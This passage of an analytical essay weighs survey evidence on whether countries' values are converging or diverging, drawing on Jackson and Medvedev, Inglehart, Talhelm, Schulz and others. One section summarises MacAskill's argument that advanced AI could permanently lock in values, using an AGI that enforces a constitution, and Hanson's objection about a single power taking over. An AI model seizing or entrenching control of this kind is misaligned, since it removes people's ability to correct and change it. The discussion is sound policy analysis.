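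Some countries moved in opposite directions. In Australia's first survey, 39 percent of respondents chose obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 percent in Pakistan's first survey. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 percent and 49 percent. Australia's score for the acceptability of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15. Jackson and Medvedev describe the two countries' early answers as fairly similar, which is true of obedience, but the gap on divorce was already 0.35 and grew to 0.59.

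They then tested whether GDP per head, income inequality, globalization, political rights and distance from the equator predicted a country's distinctiveness. Only GDP per head was a significant predictor, with richer countries further from the world median. Once the analysis included these characteristics, the upward trend over time disappeared. They suggest that rising wealth may have caused the divergence by making Western countries more emancipative without having the same effect on most others, but they add that establishing any causal link would take more research. They also measured GDP in current dollars, so it rises with inflation as well as real growth and partly stands in for the passing of time.

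The relationship between wealth and distinctiveness held in Europe but not in Asia or Africa, and the differences between Europe and the other two continents were significant. Jackson and Medvedev advise caution because these comparisons used fewer countries. Distinctiveness also ignores direction, so it can miss changes in values. If growing wealth moves an Asian country from 0.2 to 0.4 on a question where the world median is 0.3, its values have changed a good deal, but its distance from the median is still 0.1. The missing relationship in Asia therefore does not prove that wealth leaves values there unchanged.

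Countries whose values are far from the world median also tend to have citizens who agree with one another. In Sweden and Norway, for example, people largely agree on emancipative values, while people in China and Ghana agree on different ones. India and South Africa are more divided and closer to the world median. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because disagreement on a yes-or-no question is greatest when half the population says yes. A country where 95 percent say yes has little disagreement and is probably also far from the median.

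### Hong Kong and Canada

Jackson and Medvedev also compare Hong Kong and Canada, which both had a GDP per head of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. The scores below measure how justifiable people in each place considered homosexuality.

| | Around 2000 | Around 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | +0.15 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

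Hong Kong and Canada both became more accepting between 2000 and 2020, but the gap between them grew by half. Income alone cannot explain this divergence, because the two societies had about the same income as each other at both dates. Hong Kong was twice as rich in 2020 as in 2000, but still less accepting than Canada had been in 2000.

Huntington's theory does not fit this case very well either. Hong Kong was already rich in 2000, so he would have expected its people to return to traditional values, but their values moved in the same direction as Canadians' and more slowly. Present conditions other than income may also explain the difference. According to the paper, Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997 could have affected its people's values.

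A second comparison of the same two places shows convergence instead. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada. This narrowed the gap from 34 percentage points to 5, though Jackson and Medvedev use it as an example of how differently values can develop in two countries with similar growth.

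### Similar wealth, similar values

The same study also found strong evidence that wealth and values are linked. Jackson and Medvedev reduced the 40 questions to two dimensions, which captured about 81 percent of the variation between countries, and measured the distance between every pair of countries on those dimensions. They then tested which shared characteristics were associated with similar values, controlling for the others. The coefficients below can be read roughly like correlations, with 0 meaning no relationship.

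| Wave | Countries | Similar wealth | Geographic closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 52 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Similar wealth was the best predictor of similar values in every wave. Japan, for instance, is on the same side of the map as Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. This counts against reading the study as showing that wealth and values are unrelated. A link between them is also compatible with global divergence, because it would push values apart if only some countries grew rich. A defender of modernization theory could accept nearly all of these results and still expect the gaps to close when poor countries become rich.

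That defence has two weaknesses. First, location has become more important. The coefficient for geographic closeness rose from 0.13 in the third wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The first-wave coefficient is unreliable, because it rests on 11 countries and could easily be zero, but the rise doesn't depend on it. South Korea and Singapore are closer to each other on the map than New Zealand and the Netherlands are, although all four are rich. Second, countries with similar religions tend to have similar values, even at the same level of wealth.

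The other weakness is that, on these 40 questions, rich societies seem to differ from one another more than poor societies do. Jackson and Medvedev observe that the poorer side of the map is more crowded than the richer side. This is a problem even for the modest version of the historical argument, which requires only that more capable agents resemble each other more than less capable ones do.

The authors conclude that values have converged within regions while diverging across the world. The growing importance of geography does not quite establish convergence within regions, because location would also become a better predictor of values if Europe and Asia moved apart while the differences within each stayed the same. But the authors cite separate research which found that members of the European Union became more similar over time and moved away from countries in Central Asia, so at least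 one region fits their conclusion.

### Whether wealth has the same effect everywhere

To explain why wealth would make Canada more accepting than Hong Kong, Jackson and Medvedev suggest that Western history, from Athenian democracy to the Reformation and the French Revolution, gradually formed an identity based on individual freedom. Other societies may have used their growing power to affirm different traditions. Jackson and Medvedev mention the rich Arab states, where religion has not declined as income rose. Islam may have become central to an identity that distinguishes these countries from the West, or they may not have been rich long enough for religion to decline.

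Talhelm develops a more general version of this explanation in *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*. His seed theory is that wealth and technology give people more choices, and people choose according to the values they already have, so modernization can make existing differences grow, the way water makes a seed grow. He objects to what he calls the radiation theory, the view that modernization weakens every traditional culture in the same way, whatever the people in it believe.

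Talhelm's main evidence comes from within China. Farmers in the south traditionally grew rice, which needs more labour and coordination than the wheat grown in the north, and Talhelm thinks this made southern culture more collectivist, meaning more oriented toward the family and other groups. His team built an index of collectivism from census figures on divorce, living alone and living with extended family. In 1990 the correlation between rice farming and collectivism across provinces was weak and not statistically significant. By 2020, after decades of rapid growth in which many people had left farming, it was stronger and significant. Rivalry between governments would hardly explain a growing difference between Chinese provinces, though it might explain why Russia and the West have moved apart.

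The census figures are limited evidence about values. People may live with their grandparents because housing is expensive, and a correlation can become stronger because other differences between provinces have faded. Talhelm also accepts that modernizing countries share some trends, such as more divorce, more people living alone and fewer births. The seed theory is best taken as an account of only some values.

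In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson calls the divergence "mildly good news" because he wants humanity to keep a variety of values and is glad that the rest of the world is not simply following the rich West. But he doubts that the variety will last. He argues that the world's elites are probably much closer to Western values than their fellow citizens are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. His first claim has some support, since Jackson and Medvedev cite a study in which people with more education were culturally more similar to Americans, in countries around the world. But Inglehart and Welzel found large differences between Chinese and Japanese graduates, so elites do not yet agree with each other.

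Inglehart and Talhelm both think that wealth lets people act on wishes they already have, but Inglehart thinks nearly everyone wants freedom, while Talhelm thinks people in different cultures want different things. Inglehart's theory implies that young people in Hong Kong who have never known insecurity should come to answer survey questions much as young Canadians do. If Talhelm is right, security will leave them freer to answer differently.

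## The case that a society's starting point shapes where its values go

Talhelm's seed theory gives the past an important role, since what people do with new wealth depends on the values they already hold. This is one version of path dependence, which comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, societies share a trend, but each keeps a lasting offset from its history. With *v* again for values, *c* for present conditions and *h* for history,

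*v* = *g*(*c*) + *o*(*h*).

In the weak form of this claim, the function *g* that relates a society's conditions to its values is the same everywhere. If incomes double in Poland and Denmark, values move in the same direction and by the same amount, although Poland may stay behind. In the strong form, there is no common *g*. The same conditions can take two societies to quite different endpoints, and someone who knows only the conditions may be unable to predict even the direction of change.

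The weak and strong forms are not sharply distinct, because an offset that never closes is also a difference in endpoints. But the distinction matters for the argument from history. Under the weak form, poor societies that catch up in wealth also catch up in values, apart from the offset, while under the strong form, catching up in wealth may do little to bring their values closer to those of rich societies.

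### Two urns

A simple model of the strong form is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3.

In three draws, the chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the other two orders with two reds have the same chance, so the chance of two reds is also 1/4. By symmetry, one red and no reds each have a chance of 1/4 too. After any number of draws *n*, every possible number of reds has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1), because each order containing *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders.

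In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If a hundred people start with identical urns and follow identical rules, about half will end up with less than 25 percent red or more than 75 percent. Early draws affect the outcome most. The first draw moves the share from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent, while a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

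If each draw instead adds a ball of the other colour, the red share always approaches one half, whatever the starting mix. The more common colour is drawn more often, and each time it is drawn, the urn gains a ball of the less common colour. An urn that starts with 90 red balls and 10 blue has an expected red share of 50.4 percent by the time it holds a thousand balls. Under Pólya's rule, the expected share stays at 90 percent however many balls are added.

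Societies could resemble either urn. If people copy the values of those around them, or if majorities write their values into schoolbooks, then values that are already common become more so, as under Pólya's rule. If the scarcity hypothesis is right, security moves every society toward the same priorities, whatever values it started with. Both urns eventually look stable, so finding stable values in a survey doesn't show which kind of process produced them.

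### The imprint of religion and communism

The best-known evidence for path dependence and for modernization comes from the same research programme. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values*, used the first three waves of the World Values Survey, which covered 65 societies and 75 percent of the world's population. They found that economic development went together with a shift away from absolute norms and toward values that are more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. But a society's Protestant, Roman Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage still helped predict its values after they controlled for income.

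They concluded that cultural change is path dependent. They describe the weak form, since development has a similar effect in all the groups and heritage shifts the result up or down. However, the first three waves span less than twenty years, which is too short to show whether these shifts are permanent.

Inglehart and Baker found that people of different religions within a country differ much less in their values than people in different countries do. A Catholic in Germany will tend to answer survey questions more like a German Protestant than like a Catholic in Brazil. A country's religious heritage therefore mostly does not shape values through its citizens' own religious beliefs. Inglehart and Baker infer that a church once shaped the whole national culture, and that schools and mass media now pass this culture on to everyone, including people who belong to another church or to none.

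The comparison between German Catholics and Protestants is good evidence that personal belief is not the main way heritage shapes values. It is weaker evidence for the role of schools and media in particular, because the two groups also share a labour market, a welfare state and a legal system. Some of what looks like the effect of heritage could therefore be the effect of a present condition that nobody included in *c*.

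Political regimes show a similar pattern. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, reports that a country's culture zone accounts for about 70 percent of the worldwide variation between autocracy and democracy in any year since 1960. The appendix gives a range of 60 to 75 percent and divides countries into just two zones, Western and non-Western. There were waves of democratization and backsliding over these sixty years, but Western countries stayed more democratic throughout.

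This figure concerns regimes, and Welzel connects it to values by showing that democracy has correlated strongly with emancipative values over the same period. The figure also does not separate culture from wealth. Western countries were richer than most others in all those years, so part of the 70 percent may be due to *c*.

Welzel expects a society's past to slow change more than redirect it. He finds emancipative values rising in most places with survey data, though from different starting points and at different speeds. Rulers in China, Russia and elsewhere promote stories of national destiny to present freedom as a foreign value. Where they succeed, education and information raise emancipative values less. In Welzel's data, these campaigns appear to slow the rise but not stop it. Qatar and Jordan, which depend on income such as oil revenue or foreign aid, also have weaker emancipative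 values than he would expect from their education and technology.

Welzel's method complicates the idea of a constant offset. Welzel estimates the values of earlier decades from birth cohorts, as Ruck and colleagues did, and then corrects for people's tendency to become more emancipative over time. The correction is 0.002 a year for a country that scores 0.60 today, the Western average, and proportionally less for countries with lower scores, because the surveys show the fastest growth in Scandinavia, where scores are already highest. Over fifty years this amounts to 0.10 for a country at 0.60 and 0.05 for one at 0.30, so with this correction the starting gap widens over time. The estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with 446 actual survey results, but most of that reflects stable differences between countries, so it is weak evidence that the correction for growth is right.

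### The medieval Church and cousin marriage

Inglehart and Baker classify societies by heritage but do not trace how a particular event shaped later values. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) try to do this for one case in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, arguing that Western Europeans are unusually individualistic partly because the medieval Catholic Church imposed rules about marriage.

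Before the Western Church imposed its rules on marriage and family, most European populations organized their lives around extended families, much like other farming societies. They had clans, cousin marriage and, in places, polygamy. Such families depend on loyalty, obedience to elders and conformity, and children who grow up in them learn to value these things. The Church began to break up this system in late antiquity. It banned marriage between cousins, and early in the second millennium extended the ban to sixth cousins. It promoted marriage by choice and often required couples to set up their own household. It also ended legal adoption, polygamous marriage and concubinage, which left many lineages without a legitimate heir. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, independent households. Schulz and colleagues theorize that people in such households had to deal with strangers more often,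 and came to value independence and fairness toward people outside the family.

The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of the same prohibitions but never the broad ban on cousin marriage, and it was unenthusiastic about enforcement. This difference helps test the theory, because if Christianity in general made people individualistic, both churches should have had that effect.

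Schulz and colleagues calculated how many centuries each country's population had spent under each church up to 1500, allowing for later migration, so that Australia counts as largely European. They measured the strength of kinship by rates of cousin marriage and by an index that also includes polygamy, clans and extended families living together. They collected 24 measures of psychology and behaviour. Some were survey questions, including the World Values Survey question on obedience in children. Others recorded what people did, such as how often they gave blood without being paid, or how many parking tickets United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid while immunity protected them.

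Across countries, time under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with a scale that combined 17 of these measures. With latitude, terrain, access to water and suitability for farming held constant, another 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on several outcomes, including the importance of tradition and relative trust in outsiders. The associations with the Eastern Church disappeared in the same analysis. One outcome, the importance people give to behaving properly, was unrelated to any of the explanations.

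National comparisons like these don't show whether the Church affected values directly or by making countries rich. The other two parts of the study help separate these explanations. Within European countries, regions that had spent longer under the Western Church were more individualistic, less conforming and more trusting of strangers. Among adults who grew up in Europe as children of immigrants, those whose parents came from places with more centuries under the Church, or with weaker kinship, showed the same differences. These people live in the same countries, with the same schools and television, so it is hard to attribute the differences between them to national institutions.

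That last result seems to conflict with Inglehart and Baker's explanation. If schools and media alone passed on a country's heritage, the children of immigrants should have absorbed the heritage of the country where they grew up, so families evidently pass on something too. The result and the explanation can both be true, because Inglehart and Baker compared religious groups that had lived side by side for centuries, and families have had much more time to become alike than they would in a single generation.

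It is also uncertain how accidental the Church's policy was. If a few bishops happened to become preoccupied with incest, European values depend on a chance event much like an early draw from Pólya's urn. *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits* proposes instead that the strength of kinship depended mainly on how far a population lived from the centres from which innovations spread. Church leaders in Western Europe would then have developed their marriage rules because families there were already organized differently. In the paper's analysis, distance explains kinship better than exposure to the Church does, both across countries and within Europe. Exposure to the Church still explains psychological differences within Europe better than distance does, but its advantage is less clear worldwide.

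### Why neighbouring countries exaggerate the evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly has raised a more general problem for studies that trace modern differences to distant history. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, including climate, crops, religion and income. Two characteristics that vary smoothly across a map will therefore often appear related, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

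Suppose a study covers 100 countries, but they form ten blocks of ten neighbours with identical values and histories. The study then has only ten independent observations. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times larger than the one the researcher calculates. Researchers usually treat a *t* statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) above about 2 as significant, so a value of 5 would look overwhelming. The correct value would be about 1.6, which is not significant.

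In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly generated pairs of artificial variables that were pure noise except that nearby points had similar values. Even modest similarity between neighbours inflated the *t* statistics so much that the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three basic checks for geographic trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. In a later version of the criticism, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), Conley and Kelly proposed two further tests, one of which replaces the supposed historical cause with artificial noise and checks whether the noise predicts modern outcomes about as well.

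Schulz and colleagues anticipated part of this. They recalculated their national results using Timothy Conley's method for standard errors, which allows for similarity between nearby countries, and the results generally held. They also controlled for continents and the major religions. But Kelly found in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* that different corrections of this kind give markedly different answers, so passing one is not decisive.

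Comparing immigrants' children is a better defence, since they all live in the same few countries. It does not fully remove the problem, because their parents' countries of origin still cluster geographically, and neighbours such as Morocco and Algeria share much more than marriage customs. Defenders of such studies can also object that removing geographic trends may remove the effect itself. The Church spread from one region to the next, so if it changed people's values, those changes would follow the same geographic pattern that the checks remove.

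The same criticism applies to modernization theory. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for similarity between related nations. Simulations suggested that most of the usual methods of controlling for it were inadequate. When the researchers reanalysed twelve published correlations with better controls for geography and shared ancestry, about half were no longer distinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.81 between income and self-expression values also counts Norway and Sweden as independent evidence. The criticism therefore makes both explanations less certain, and gives little reason to prefer present conditions to history.

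### Whether abolition could have failed

All these studies compare societies within the one history that happened. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether humanity as a whole could have ended up with different values. His main example is slavery, which nearly every large society accepted for most of recorded history. The campaign that did most to end it began among a small number of people, many of them Quakers, in eighteenth-century Britain and its American colonies. He argues that if that campaign had failed, a world with modern technology might still have slavery. Some historians think economic change would have ended it anyway.

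MacAskill bases his general argument on the theory of cultural evolution. In passages that Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that a dominant culture tends to entrench itself, and that a culture can grow through conquest, immigration, a high birth rate or an advantage in a new environment. None of these depends on whether the culture's moral views are correct. A culture that gets ahead early can then stay ahead, much as red does in Pólya's urn after a few lucky draws.

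MacAskill imagines re-running history 100 times until each world reaches today's level of technology. He thinks it more than 50 percent likely that between 10 and 90 of these worlds would hold over 1 percent of their people in slavery. The range is wide, but it excludes the view that abolition was practically certain once technology had advanced far enough.

Johannes Ackva, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge who once studied under Welzel, thinks this underrates survey researchers' finding that development and values are related in similar ways in societies that began in very different places. If wealth and education reliably lead people to value individual freedom, then few worlds with today's technology would keep slaves, and fewer than MacAskill expects. Ackva adds that the answer depends on what "today's technology" includes. A world with our machines but without mass education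 or widely shared wealth would lack the conditions that, according to modernization theory, change people's values.

Ackva attaches two caveats to the objection. The first is that the theory works best for countries that follow others. Once some countries have become rich and more tolerant, researchers can predict that the next ones will do the same, but nobody predicted that the security of the 1950s and 1960s would produce a generation concerned with the environment and sexual freedom. The emergence of new moral ideas in the leading countries may be much less predictable than their later spread. The second caveat is that a broad trend may not determine the particular values that matter. Societies might reliably become more cosmopolitan, for example, and still differ in how much they care about people in the distant future.

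The first caveat is especially damaging in the case of slavery, because abolition was once a new idea at the frontier. The surveys began in 1981, after the campaign against slavery had won almost everywhere, and the countries in them had been trading with, conquering and copying one another for centuries. As evidence of how else history might have gone, these countries are therefore closer to a single case than to a hundred independent ones. Ackva's argument does give reason to think it less likely that a rich, well-educated democracy would *reintroduce* slavery, and some reason to think that abolition could have succeeded by more than one route.

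### How advanced AI could make early choices permanent

Even if early events have shaped today's values, their influence might fade over thousands of years. MacAskill addresses this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He accepts that civilization has changed constantly so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to remove much of what has kept values changing.

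His main example is a government that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and puts the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers. It stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty similarly, provided each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

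At present, rulers die and cannot choose what their successors will believe. AGI might also lead to technologies that greatly extend life, let people fix their own beliefs, or let them choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems that could make up most of the future population. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Cohort replacement, which accounts for much of the change in the surveys, requires that people die and that children differ from their parents. If either stopped being true, a society's values could stop changing and stay as they were at that point.

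The changes could come in stages. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable, before any of the permanent mechanisms exist. He gives the American founders as a possible example. If the United States wins the race to build superintelligence and sets up lasting institutions on liberal principles, decisions from the 1780s will have shaped the very long run. Overall, he expects the variance in how good possible futures would be to fall by about a third this century.

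Hanson had already objected to the version of this argument in *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any individual, yet their values still change a great deal, and that people keep rewriting software even though it does not age. He concludes that MacAskill must be assuming that a single power with stable values takes over the world, and he doubts that any AI system will advance fast enough to make this possible. He thinks values might also stabilise without a takeover, if long competition between many groups made the fittest values the most common. MacAskill favours strong central institutions that would limit competition so that humanity could reflect on its values, but Hanson warns that these institutions might cause the lock-in MacAskill fears.

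The 2025 essay answers part of this. A firm's values change partly because its founders leave and nobody can bring them back to check their successors' work, whereas a government could reload a stored AGI. Some mechanisms also do not require a single world power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, for instance, many groups could permanently keep whatever they settled first. But the answer assumes that developers can give an AGI a chosen goal and confirm that it has kept it. If they cannot, the first powerful systems may still determine the future's values, but those values would not be the ones anyone intended.

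## Why studies of the same surveys disagree

Researchers who disagree about step 1 mostly analyse the same surveys, but some measure which direction countries' values are moving and others measure how far apart those values are. So a study can find that countries are moving in the same direction without contradicting Jackson and Medvedev, who measured distance and found a small overall divergence.

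### Direction and distance

*Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) measured the direction of change, using 51 years of data from 78 countries. It covered individualistic practices, such as divorce and living alone, and values, such as the importance of friends compared with family and whether people want children to learn independence. An Association for Psychological Science press release, *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, puts the worldwide rise in individualism since 1960 at about 12 percent. Practices became clearly more individualistic in 34 of 41 countries, and values in 39 of 53. Values became substantially less individualistic in Armenia, China, Croatia, Ukraine and Uruguay.

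This is good evidence for a shared direction but not for convergence, and the study describes the remaining cultural differences as sizable. Most of the countries where individualistic values did not rise were among the least developed. If those countries were also among the least individualistic to begin with, which seems likely, the worldwide trend moved countries further apart.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, also mainly measured the direction of change. They used answers from 495,011 people in 110 countries to build three scales, which run from collectivism to individualism, from duty to joy and from distrust to trust. In the countries with surveys at least 15 years apart, the average score for individualism rose from 44 to 48 and joy rose by 11 points. Trust fell by 10 points, although they had not expected a clear trend.

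Younger people were more individualistic than older people in rich democracies, but this difference was smaller in low-income countries. This suggests that the two groups of countries are further apart among the young than among the old.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel conclude that economic development and generational change explain about half of the variation in individualism and joy, and that the other half is specific to each country and lasting. Their model has the form

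value = *a* + *b* × log(income) + *g*,

where *a* is a constant for each country and *g* is an effect for each generation. The model can estimate how large *a* is, but it assumes that *a* never changes, so it cannot test whether the country-specific gaps are shrinking. For individualism, the country-specific part has a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cool, wet climate. Climate varies smoothly across the map, so Kelly's warning about neighbouring countries applies here too.

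Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, measured both direction and distance. They chose 18 countries to represent the world's cultural variety and compared about 28,000 respondents from 1995–1998 with about 30,000 from the same countries in 2010–2014. Values generally shifted toward those of rich, individualistic Western countries, but the distances between countries changed differently from topic to topic:

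| Topic | Direction | Distance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities people want in children | Away from religion and obedience, toward independence and responsibility | Shrank |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide | Toward acceptance | Grew |
| What matters in life | Religion and work less important; family, friends and leisure more | Stayed about the same |

Kaasa and Minkov's result for moral questions agrees with Jackson and Medvedev's. The results for children's qualities are harder to reconcile, because Jackson and Medvedev found that the question about obedience was one of the most divergent. Kaasa and Minkov looked at the qualities as a group, covered fewer countries and started about fifteen years later, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

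The answer also depends on whose values a study compares. In *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021) measured the distances between the values of 85 ethnic and language groups in 25 African countries, on subjects such as gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners and obedience to authority. Almost every group was most similar to the other groups in its own country. The Yoruba of Nigeria, for instance, did not cluster with the Yoruba of Benin. Groups within a country were closer together where income was higher (a correlation of −0.54 between income and distance) and further apart where more men worked in agriculture (0.64).

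These correlations compare richer countries with poorer ones and do not follow any country as it develops. If development does have this effect, it makes values converge within countries but leaves the differences between countries in place. Groups that share a government also share schools, laws and media, so they might grow more alike for reasons that have little to do with wealth.

### A late start or a lower ceiling

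Even a correct measurement of distance can mislead if it covers too short a period. Suppose that acceptance of divorce spreads through each country along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to persuade. The logistic function describes such a curve:

*v*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−0.1(*t* − *m*))).

*v* is the share of people who accept divorce in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, and *m*, the midpoint, is the year the share reaches half of that ceiling. Country A has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint at year 30. Country B has its midpoint twenty years later, at year 50. The table gives B's path with the same ceiling as A and then with a ceiling of 0.5. Gaps are calculated before rounding.

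| Year | A | B, ceiling 1 | Gap | B, ceiling 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

If B has the same ceiling as A, the gap grows more than tenfold in forty years and almost disappears in the next forty. A researcher with data for only the first forty years would correctly report a large divergence, even though B is repeating what A did twenty years earlier. If B's ceiling is 0.5, the gap peaks at about 0.63 near year 48 and then narrows a little without falling back below 0.5.

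Researchers don't know B's midpoint in advance, so they would struggle to tell the two cases apart at year 40, even though B is at 0.27 in one and 0.13 in the other. For the first forty years, a country with a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint at year 58 scores within 0.01 of one with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint at year 50. That difference is too small to detect in a survey of 1,000 people. By year 80, the first country is at 0.90 and the second at 0.48. The World Values Survey has run for a little over forty years, and for many countries the series is much shorter.

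Public opinion can stay nearly flat for many years before it shifts, as it did in the United States on same-sex relations. The General Social Survey asks US adults whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. According to Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022), 11 percent answered "not wrong at all" in 1973 and 13 percent in 1990. The share then rose to 29 percent in 2000, 43 percent in 2010 and 61 percent in 2021. Someone looking only at the data from 1973 to 1990 could easily have concluded that American opinion on this subject had settled.

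But a delay does not explain every gap. If acceptance of homosexuality follows a logistic curve, Canada's rise from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020 implies a rate of roughly 0.054 a year. Hong Kong started at 0.29 and would have reached about 0.55 by 2020 on the same curve, but its actual score was 0.44. Hong Kong was therefore changing more slowly than Canada had at the same level, or heading for a lower ceiling. This comparison covers one pair of places and one question, but it could be repeated for many others.

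### What the plateau shows

On the seven questions with the strongest divergence, differences between countries grew mainly over the first five waves and then levelled off. Jackson and Medvedev also tested several curves for the change in value distinctiveness over time, and the results suggested that divergence slowed gradually rather than stopping at a particular point.

The 33 countries with surveys in all three decades give the clearest evidence. Their average distinctiveness changed by −0.004 between the 2000s and the 2010s, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.002. In the full sample, distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.005 per decade. The interval for the 33 countries excludes an increase that large, so divergence among them probably slowed. But it includes a small further increase, no change, and a fall large enough to cancel the earlier rise.

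The gap between A and B levels off whether their ceilings are equal or unequal. With equal ceilings, it stays between 0.44 and 0.46 from year 35 to year 45 before it closes. With unequal ceilings, it levels off for longer, staying close to 0.6 from year 40 to year 60. A plateau is therefore evidence that countries will not keep moving apart at the old pace, but little evidence of whether they will come together.

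Averaging over 40 questions makes the plateau even harder to interpret. Countries might be converging on some questions and diverging on others, as Kaasa and Minkov found, and the two trends could cancel out in the average.

### Which questions, and on what scale

Jackson and Medvedev needed questions that appeared in every wave, so their measure leaves out any question added after 1981. The remaining questions include several on sexual morality, where Western opinion has changed a great deal. The choice of questions affects the average, though it does not bias the answer to each question. A study using only Kaasa and Minkov's questions about children would have found convergence, while one using only their moral questions would have found divergence.

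People in richer countries also do not give more liberal answers on every subject. *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale* (Rigoli, 2025) found that they were more liberal about abortion, divorce, homosexuality and suicide, and more supportive of equal access to jobs for women. But they favoured tighter limits on immigration and were more accepting of economic inequality. Emancipative values cover subjects such as abortion, divorce and women's access to jobs but not immigration or economic inequality, so a study of them alone would miss part of how rich and poor countries differ.

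The format of a question also matters. Respondents can choose at most five qualities that children should learn, so a parent who cares about obedience as much as ever might drop it to make room for responsibility. Some interviewers did not enforce the limit, and Jackson and Medvedev excluded 20,380 people, about 5 percent of their sample, who had chosen more than five. Including them did not change the results.

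Jackson and Medvedev put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same change on that scale can mean different things for different questions. On a yes-or-no question, a rise of 0.1 means that the share of people saying yes grew by 10 percentage points. On a ten-point question, it could mean that nearly everyone moved up by one point.

Whether a gap is growing can also depend on how a researcher expresses it, because the scale has a top and a bottom. In the example with equal ceilings, the difference between A and B grows from 4 to 46 percentage points and then shrinks back to 4. The ratio of A's share to B's falls throughout, from about 7 to almost 1, which looks like steady convergence. The odds of acceptance (the share who accept divided by the share who do not) are about 7.4 times as high in A as in B every year, which looks like no change. All three descriptions are accurate. Percentage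 points are easiest to interpret, but they make a growing gap likely whenever one country leaves the bottom of the scale before another.

The gap between Hong Kong and Canada widened under either choice. If their scores are treated as shares, the odds of acceptance in Canada were about 2.4 times those in Hong Kong around 2000 and 3.6 times around 2020. These ratios are approximate because the scores are averages of answers on a ten-point scale.

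### Disagreement within countries

National averages also don't show how much people within a country disagree. Rigoli measured this with the standard deviation of individual answers, using up to 339 national surveys from all seven waves. People in rich countries disagreed more about abortion, divorce, homosexuality and suicide, while people in poor countries disagreed more about the economy, gender equality and immigration, and differed more in where they stood between left and right. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend over time in disagreement within countries.

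Part of Rigoli's result may again be arithmetic, because answers can vary more when the average is near the middle of the scale. Rigoli found that countries with averages closer to the middle were more divided on these moral questions and on gender equality, but not on the economy, immigration or left-right position, so arithmetic does not explain the whole pattern. The results for gender equality, immigration and left-right position are also less certain, because each is based on a single question.

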